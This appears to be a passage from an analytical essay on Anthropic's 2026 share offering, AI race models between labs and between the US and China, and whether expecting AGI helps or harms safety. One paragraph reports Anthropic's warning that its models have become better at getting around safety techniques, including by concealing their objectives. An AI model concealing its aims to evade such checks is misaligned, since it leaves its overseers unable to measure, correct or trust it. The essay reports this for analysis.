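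Gruber's argument about the size of the ambition is stronger, because Anthropic's plans don't fit neatly into either half of the break-even calculation. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments for weeks. Many people would call that AGI, but it would also be an ordinary product sold at listed prices. An investor who expects Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold is betting on much better AI, whether or not anyone ever declares it AGI.

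Optimists also make an argument about revenue that resembles the one about AGI. Ingram notes that they put Anthropic's "addressable market", the total spending it could compete for, at more than $40 trillion. One percent of that would be $400 billion a year, about six times its current sales, but the calculation doesn't show that Anthropic could get even that share.

### What Anthropic tells investors about AGI

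A misleading statement in an S-1 can bring a lawsuit, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is worth comparing with what the company says elsewhere. The regulator's staff review an S-1 before the shares go on sale, but they don't vouch for it. The cover carries the standard statement that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

Anthropic is as bold about the benefits of AI in its S-1 as on any podcast. It tells investors that "intelligence is something humans can build" and that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic introduces the comparison with "We believe" and gives no date beyond "rapidly". The comparison is therefore an opinion, and the record of Anthropic's leaders suggests they sincerely hold it.

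The S-1 is more specific about AI that improves AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Companies selling shares routinely warn that rivals may beat them, but Anthropic is unusual in expecting the outcome to depend on how well AI can do AI research. Its plan is close to OpenAI's target of an automated researcher.

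In the amended version, Anthropic goes further and says that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold comes from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and crossing it would trigger extra safety rules.

That sentence is listed among the risk factors, but many investors would welcome the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up. Companies are usually tempted to overstate their risks, but that temptation is weaker here because exaggerating the speedup could lead to a lawsuit for hype. The word "may" gives Anthropic some protection. Still, the statement agrees with METR's estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled, and it is probably the best evidence in the S-1 that Anthropic plans around a definite technical goal.

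Anthropic had made a similar claim in a June essay. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They said this was leading towards recursive self-improvement. A passage of the S-1 that Nolan quotes says only that models write "a large and growing share of our code", but it adds that they increasingly do the company's research, including its safety research. In the S-1, which investors can sue over, Anthropic thus kept its claim that AI is speeding up AI research.

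Anthropic's statements about catastrophe changed more. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, Nolan reports. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers don't take proper precautions. The wording doesn't commit the company to sharing those concerns, and it is hard to tell from it that the chief executive considers the danger so likely.

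Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match the company's "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

The S-1 and the essays mostly agree on slowing down. The June essay called for keeping open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will not hold back by itself. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but the other measures have to apply to the whole industry. A month after the S-1 came out, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which goes somewhat beyond what the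 S-1 had described to investors.

Ordinary shareholders could do little to stop a longer delay. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company appoints most of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. These arrangements make it easier for Anthropic to give up profit for safety, but they don't require it to.

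### Is the danger a selling point?

Critics who think warnings of disaster are good publicity can point to the timing of the June essay, which appeared three days after the confidential filing, according to the Miami Herald. The share sale also shows that the warnings didn't put many buyers off.

The State of AI, a news site, makes the good counterargument that no bank selling shares in a company worth up to $2 trillion wants headlines in which its client's alignment lead says there is no plan, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such stories. The length of the risk section, about 94 of 335 pages, isn't evidence of a sales pitch either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers' caution alone could explain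 most of those pages.

Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down the danger. In his reading, Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company, so it discusses existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a routine engineering problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety. Anthropic also has a legal motive for restraint. It warns investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

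The S-1 fits Mowshowitz's reading better than the idea that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares. If that were the plan, Anthropic would have stated the danger as its own opinion and put it near the front, where it put the promise of cures for major diseases. The June essay is harder to judge, because the same words could come from sincere worry or a publicity plan.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes the broader objection that a prospectus covers only what AI might cost shareholders. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. Human extinction is an extreme example of what this leaves out. If AI killed everyone, the shares would be worthless, but so would any cash an investor had kept instead. Even someone who accepts Amodei's 10 to 25 percent estimate therefore has no financial reason to pay less for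 the shares because of it. This makes the market price of an AI company almost no guide to how dangerous its investors think AI is.

### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a period when prices rise far above what the assets will ever earn, because buyers expect to sell to somebody more optimistic. Ingram reports that many people think Anthropic's share sale is part of one. The strongest evidence for their view is that Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its sales, since its customers can leave much more quickly than it can get out of a five-year lease. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic would need nearly $1.9 trillion of revenue to support its $895 billion of commitments. If most of the bills came due over ten years, that would be about $187 billion a year, almost three times its current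 revenue.

Some of the money also returns to the investors who supplied it. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, according to Dina. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, which Google will count as sales. Anthropic's growth thus makes Google's results look better, but if Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time. Anthropic also rents computing from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

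The evidence against a bubble comes mostly from customers' spending. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous year, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies buying AI only because it was fashionable would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, although some of these customers are presumably start-ups spending investors' money.

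Anthropic's computing costs have also fallen relative to its revenue, from $2.51 for every dollar of revenue at the beginning of 2025 to less than a fifth of that in the second quarter of 2026. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and in June, before the share sale, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover several years of losses at the recent rate, but if sales collapsed, it would not cover the computing Anthropic has promised to buy.

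So Anthropic is a counterexample to the simple bubble argument, that AI companies have a story about AGI and no real business. A more careful version could still be right, because many investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. Ingram compares AI with the internet in the late 1990s, when investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars or more on companies whose ideas often worked a decade later. Railways are an older example, and Chakravorti traces the modern prospectus to the losses of the railway manias. Both technologies changed the world about as much as their promoters had said they would.

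If several labs built AGI at about the same time, they might compete until most of the benefit went to customers. Shareholders who had been right about the technology could then lose money because they had paid too much for their shares. Anthropic's shareholders could do well without AGI if the company's sales kept growing for another two years and its rivals failed to force prices down.

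## Does the idea of a finish line make labs and countries race?

A lab that built AGI well ahead of its rivals could keep gains that competition would otherwise pass to customers. Each lab therefore has a reason to hurry, which is dangerous if it means less testing. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a simple model of this problem two years before OpenAI was founded.

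### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

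A team can therefore make up for weaker engineering by being less careful. The temptation to do this depends on how much the teams differ in skill. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ, and when μ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The temptation also depends on enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

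Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

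s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team sets its precautions at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Extra teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage it gets from a cut stays the same. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely.

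More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when the teams have more information. If each of the two teams knows its own ability, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. The chance also rises to 67 percent if both teams know both abilities. The leader then has to be careless enough that its rival stops trying to overtake it, and a leader that is only 0.1 ahead sets its precautions at 0.1.

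Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. But Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams are safer in most cases, so they favour mergers and anything that builds trust. They are less sure whether teams should share information, because secrecy might reduce risk but also makes trust harder to build.

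### Two labs and a prize of 100

A smaller example shows how much the incentive to race depends on how the winner and loser divide the gains. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A fast lab beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. The chance of a disaster, which leaves both labs with nothing, is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one is fast and 25 percent if both are.

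A lab's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its average share of the prize if there is no disaster. For example, if the winner gets 55 and the loser 45, a fast lab with an 80% chance of beating a careful one has an average share of 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53.

| This lab | Its rival | Winner takes all 100 | Winner gets 55, loser 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |
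| Fast | Careful | 0.85 × 80 = 68 | 0.85 × 53 = 45.05 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.85 × 20 = 17 | 0.85 × 47 = 39.95 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 | 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 |

When the winner takes all, a lab does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful or fast. It gets 68 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 37.5 instead of 17 against a fast one. Both labs therefore hurry and get 37.5 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

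With the 55–45 split, a lab does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful or fast. It gets 47.5 instead of 45.05 against a careful rival, and 39.95 instead of 37.5 against a fast one. The technology and its dangers are the same as before. Labs switch to being fast when the winner's share passes about 60, so they can race even when the prize is far from winner-takes-all.

The size of the prize does not affect the labs' choices here. Raising it to 100,000 would only multiply every figure in the table by a thousand. So persuading these labs that only one of them will profit from AGI would make them hurry, but telling them that AGI is worth trillions would not. They act on how they expect the prize to be divided, and if they wrongly expect only one lab to profit, they run a 25 percent risk of disaster instead of 5 percent for a prize they would have shared anyway.

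The example's most important omission is how bad a disaster could be. In it, a disaster is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If each lab instead counted a disaster as a loss of more than 205, about twice the prize, both would be careful even when the winner took all. The size of the prize would then matter too, because a larger prize could outweigh the same loss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a gloomier result. In it, a catastrophe harms both sides no matter who causes it, so it doesn't affect either side's decision, and the fear of being beaten dominates. This is persuasive if a lab believes its own restraint would hardly reduce the danger. In the two-lab example, however, a lab that slows down cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so the size of the disaster still affects its decision. Much of the disagreement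 about racing depends on whether a lab thinks somebody else will cause the disaster anyway.

The labs in the example also choose only once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and teams that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. Over many rounds, a lab could respond to a rival's rushing by rushing too, which gives the rival a reason to stay careful. Real labs have customers and regulators who can punish carelessness. Nobody knows the true odds of disaster. People outside the labs, who would suffer most of the harm, have no say in the example.

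### How would the labs divide the prize?

The argument that one lab would take nearly everything depends on recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab is three months ahead when AI begins to speed up its research tenfold. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Its lead is still three months on the calendar, but it may now have a product nobody else can match, or the means to stop others from catching up.

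People in the industry take this possibility seriously. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn of 2026 about three ways AI development might end. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research.

The argument for a shared prize is that followers can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that America's adversaries can learn from the publicly released models that the Pentagon's systems are built on, without breaking into the systems themselves. Open-weight models also limit what a leader can charge, since anyone can download them.

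So far the evidence suggests that several companies can share the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both have very large revenue, and in September 2026 OpenAI led in mathematics while Anthropic led in software. But the open-weight models DeepSeek and GLM still trail, having solved only about half as many of the hard physics problems as Astra did. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use, so a lab can protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own research. The market could therefore stop rewarding several companies just when AI research speeds up.

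*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much as its business.

| Case in Gan's model | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
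|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs race, but a head start counts half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, and speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of a head start to make the labs in the model race at the assumed pace. So the model can't show that real labs hurry because of the prize. But if the assumptions are roughly right, weakening the contest makes a large difference, even if each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

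Gan also finds that if all labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since no lab could get ahead by making a discovery first. Armstrong and colleagues find that information raises the danger, but their model concerns information about rivals' progress, and a lab that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry. In practice, labs would publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals could read their findings too.

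Labs can't agree to split the market, because antitrust law forbids it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, writes that even the safety work OpenAI said it was doing with Anthropic and Google made many people suspect other motives. One alternative is a windfall clause, a developer's advance promise to share extraordinary gains from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such promises using Armstrong and colleagues' model. A windfall clause reduces racing only if rivals believe the winner would keep the promise.

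### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The switch would typically come once the project looked more likely than not to succeed within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this would merge two teams near the end of the race. It would also reduce enmity beforehand, because a lab that plans to help a safe winner minds losing less.

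The promise has a serious gap. It applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so OpenAI can carry on if it considers itself equally close. In the model, if teams know one another's abilities, the danger is greatest when the top two are nearly level. So the promise is clearest when one lab is far ahead, which is when that lab can most easily be careful. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed.

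OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its newer principles leave out the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noticed the omission and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI didn't announce that it was withdrawing the promise. But collaborating with a rival for a while is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop competing with it.

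By the autumn of 2026 Altman considered AGI close, and Anthropic was telling investors that AI might soon dramatically speed up its research. Someone who took OpenAI's Charter literally might have expected the company at least to explain why its promise to stop competing didn't apply. OpenAI would find that promise very hard to keep, because its investors valued it at $852 billion on the expectation that it would go on competing.

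### A race with China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the recommendation and argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, makes the other country more likely to race, and might not give the winner the total dominance that would justify the race. The Manhattan Project is also a less encouraging precedent than the commission may have intended, because American scientists built the bomb out of fear of a German one and learned near the end of the war that Germany had never come close.

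Altman had made a similar comparison in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officers of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that Altman was using the warning as a sales pitch.

There is little public evidence of such a project. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan aims to spread AI across many industries, most urgently to help the economy and deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely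 useful technology more than one that rivals the human mind.

Official plans are weak evidence about what a government does in secret. Better evidence against a serious state attempt to build AGI by scaling is that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which such an attempt would require. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think needs a body that can act in the physical world.

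Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, concludes that American companies are racing to AGI and China isn't. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it through their investments or looser regulation. The Transformer article isn't independent support for his conclusion, because its author wrote the underlying research with him.

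The lobbying record supports the point about benefits. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties who said at a May 2025 hearing that they wanted to beat China, and Altman, who asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Some of these people may sincerely fear China and also profit from saying so.

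The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the contest between the countries is real, and describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He is partly right, because a country can compete hard over AI in its army and factories without aiming at AGI. But that kind of competition has no finish line, and coming second in it is much less frightening. The case for accepting a large risk of disaster depends on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently.

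Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly worries that the story could be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern, arguing that China may feel compelled to race, and that officials on either side might then tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. There are some signs of pressure on China. Beijing has dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" meant to hold it back. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, as saying that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". But Xu was wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and a company that is behind has ordinary reasons to hurry.

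### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That made the labs' most ambitious term an official name for the whole technology, including systems that are nowhere near superintelligent, so in this use it doesn't refer to a finish line.

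In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed a human must be involved before AI launches any major military operation. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

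Neither government seems to have slowed down. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

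In terms of the two-lab example, the agreements might slightly reduce the chance of disaster, but they don't change what either country expects to gain by being first. They are still evidence against the strongest version of the race story, because a government that believed its rival was about to win permanent dominance would have little use for an incident channel. The two countries' fears also differ. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when China's minister of state security wrote about the dangers of AI in September, his main concern was social stability, followed by cyber threats, and he didn't mention human extinction.

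### Would ordinary competition be just as hasty?

Companies rushed products long before anyone promised AGI. A congressional investigation found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under heavy pressure to keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing was trying to avoid losing orders to a rival, not to reach a finish line. Frontier labs compete for customers in the same way, so they would probably cut some corners even without the idea of AGI.

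Political talk of a race doesn't depend on AGI either. Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, still talked about a race after they stopped treating AGI as the finish line. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

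Dropping the finish line did change policy, however. Transformer reports that Biden's officials restricted chip exports partly because they thought the first country to reach AGI might gain an irreversible advantage, which would make every advanced chip sold to China a risk. Selling China chips makes more sense if winning means selling American technology everywhere, and Sacks argued for having Chinese AI run on American chips. Both groups of officials agreed that the US was in a race, but they drew opposite conclusions about exports because they disagreed about AGI. Views on AGI don't fully explain export policy, since the Trump administration has recently tightened the restrictions again.

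The two-lab example suggests when commercial motives are enough to explain a race between companies. If customers stay with whoever leads, as they largely did with search engines, the winner's share passes 60 and labs race even without the idea of AGI. If customers switch easily or use several models, as many do now, the labs in the example would be careful, so some further belief must explain why real labs hurry. Expecting one lab to pull permanently ahead would be enough to make them hurry.

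Commercial rivalry probably explains most of the hurry to release products, because a company that ships late loses sales this quarter whatever happens with AGI. It explains less well why OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google when they had nothing to sell, or why investors gave billions of dollars to Safe Superintelligence when it had no product. For an established lab, the best evidence that the idea of a finish line makes it race would be a decision to give up both sales and safety testing to reach automated research sooner, because a company concerned only with its customers would have no reason to give up the sales.

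## Does the AGI framing help or harm safety?

Expecting AGI can make a lab hurry, but it can also make people careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei recalls that he was already working on the dangers of AI in 2016, years before he had a product to sell, because he thought AI would one day capture "the incredible power of cognition". Critics of the industry think expecting AGI does more harm than good because it draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing, makes a few companies look like the only responsible builders, and gives those companies a moral reason to rush.

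### Safety teams and the missing 20 percent

Any software company has a reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but it has much less reason to study whether a model more capable than its developers might deceive them, unless somebody there expects to build one. So belief in AGI is the most likely explanation for the labs' early research on losing control of AI. Safety frameworks have a similar origin, since they specify safeguards for abilities that models don't have yet. OpenAI's framework already had a "critical" category for cybersecurity when the company gave Astra that rating in September 2026.

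OpenAI's record also shows how weak a safety commitment can be. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. Alignment means making an AI's aims match what people intend. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira was already unconvinced when he wrote *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

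In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received close to 20 percent. Its computing power came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

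One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It also seems to have covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI added more. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units at that point and its supply tripled every year (an invented rate), it would have 2,700 units three years later, and the team's full 20 would be 0.7 percent of them.

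Other teams with AGI in their name or mission did not last either. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI had created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. It later moved the team's seven members elsewhere and gave their leader the title "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

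An article in Lawfare argues that the 2024 resignations should worry anyone who thinks those who resigned were honest about the danger. They gave up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem they considered most important, which makes sense only if they thought OpenAI had abandoned it. Someone who thinks their fears were mistaken could conclude that OpenAI dropped a team it didn't need. Either way, the expectation of AGI led to the creation of these teams but didn't protect them.

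Outsiders can't easily tell whether the labs do better now, because they have little data on safety spending. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks, but he doesn't give the fraction. Even a published budget would be hard to interpret, because some safety work also serves the business. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, also protects an asset worth billions.

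### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes them and replies that both kinds of risk deserve attention. The editors' complaint depends on a causal claim, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits into two steps. First, talk of existential risk produces effects such as more hype and investment. Second, those effects detract from work on present harms. The first step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

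The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

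The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should also lower people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, first test | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
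| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, no effect |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, no effect |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5 percent threshold. Only the 0.42 drop in perceived impact supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

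This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the results can't show the effect of years of coverage. Many critics also worry less about public opinion than about where officials and funders put their effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about the experiments. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

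The essay *AGI Hype* argues that the industry would like policy to concentrate on AGI. In its account, if AGI never comes, companies will have sold ordinary AI under loose rules while officials prepared for AGI and neglected copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. If AGI does come, today's business plans will hardly matter. This is a neat account of the incentives, but it fits the lobbying record badly. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's safety bill SB 1047, which an investor would presumably have welcomed if it were a harmless diversion. California has also legislated on both catastrophic risk and present-day uses of AI. In the autumn of 2025 the governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and about two weeks later a law on companion chatbots. One state's record can't rule out the possibility that a focus on AGI crowds out other AI legislation in Congress,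 which passes far fewer laws.

Competition for resources is more direct inside a lab, because a chip can do only one job at a time. At OpenAI, though, the team working on superintelligence was the one that ran short of chips.

Talk of extinction may affect the public less than both its critics and its promoters suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that it has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that hearing about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more than hearing about extinction does.

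### The most careful builder

Amodei justifies building a technology he considers dangerous with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, other companies copy it, and the industry becomes safer than if Anthropic didn't exist. One mechanism he describes is hiring. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. This is plausible, since labs compete hard for researchers, but the only evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to remain among the leading labs for others to follow it, so it also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

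In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he writes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and should not be the one to set the pace.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used numbers to illustrate the argument for continuing AI development. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Stopping while others continue would then seem to make a good outcome less likely.

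The conclusion depends on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to slow down. Suppose that if they did, the chance of a good outcome would be 95 percent. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, stopping would be better only if it had at least a 57 percent chance of persuading them. If Anthropic had only an even chance of winning, continuing would give a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, and stopping would need only a 29 percent chance of persuading them to be the better choice.

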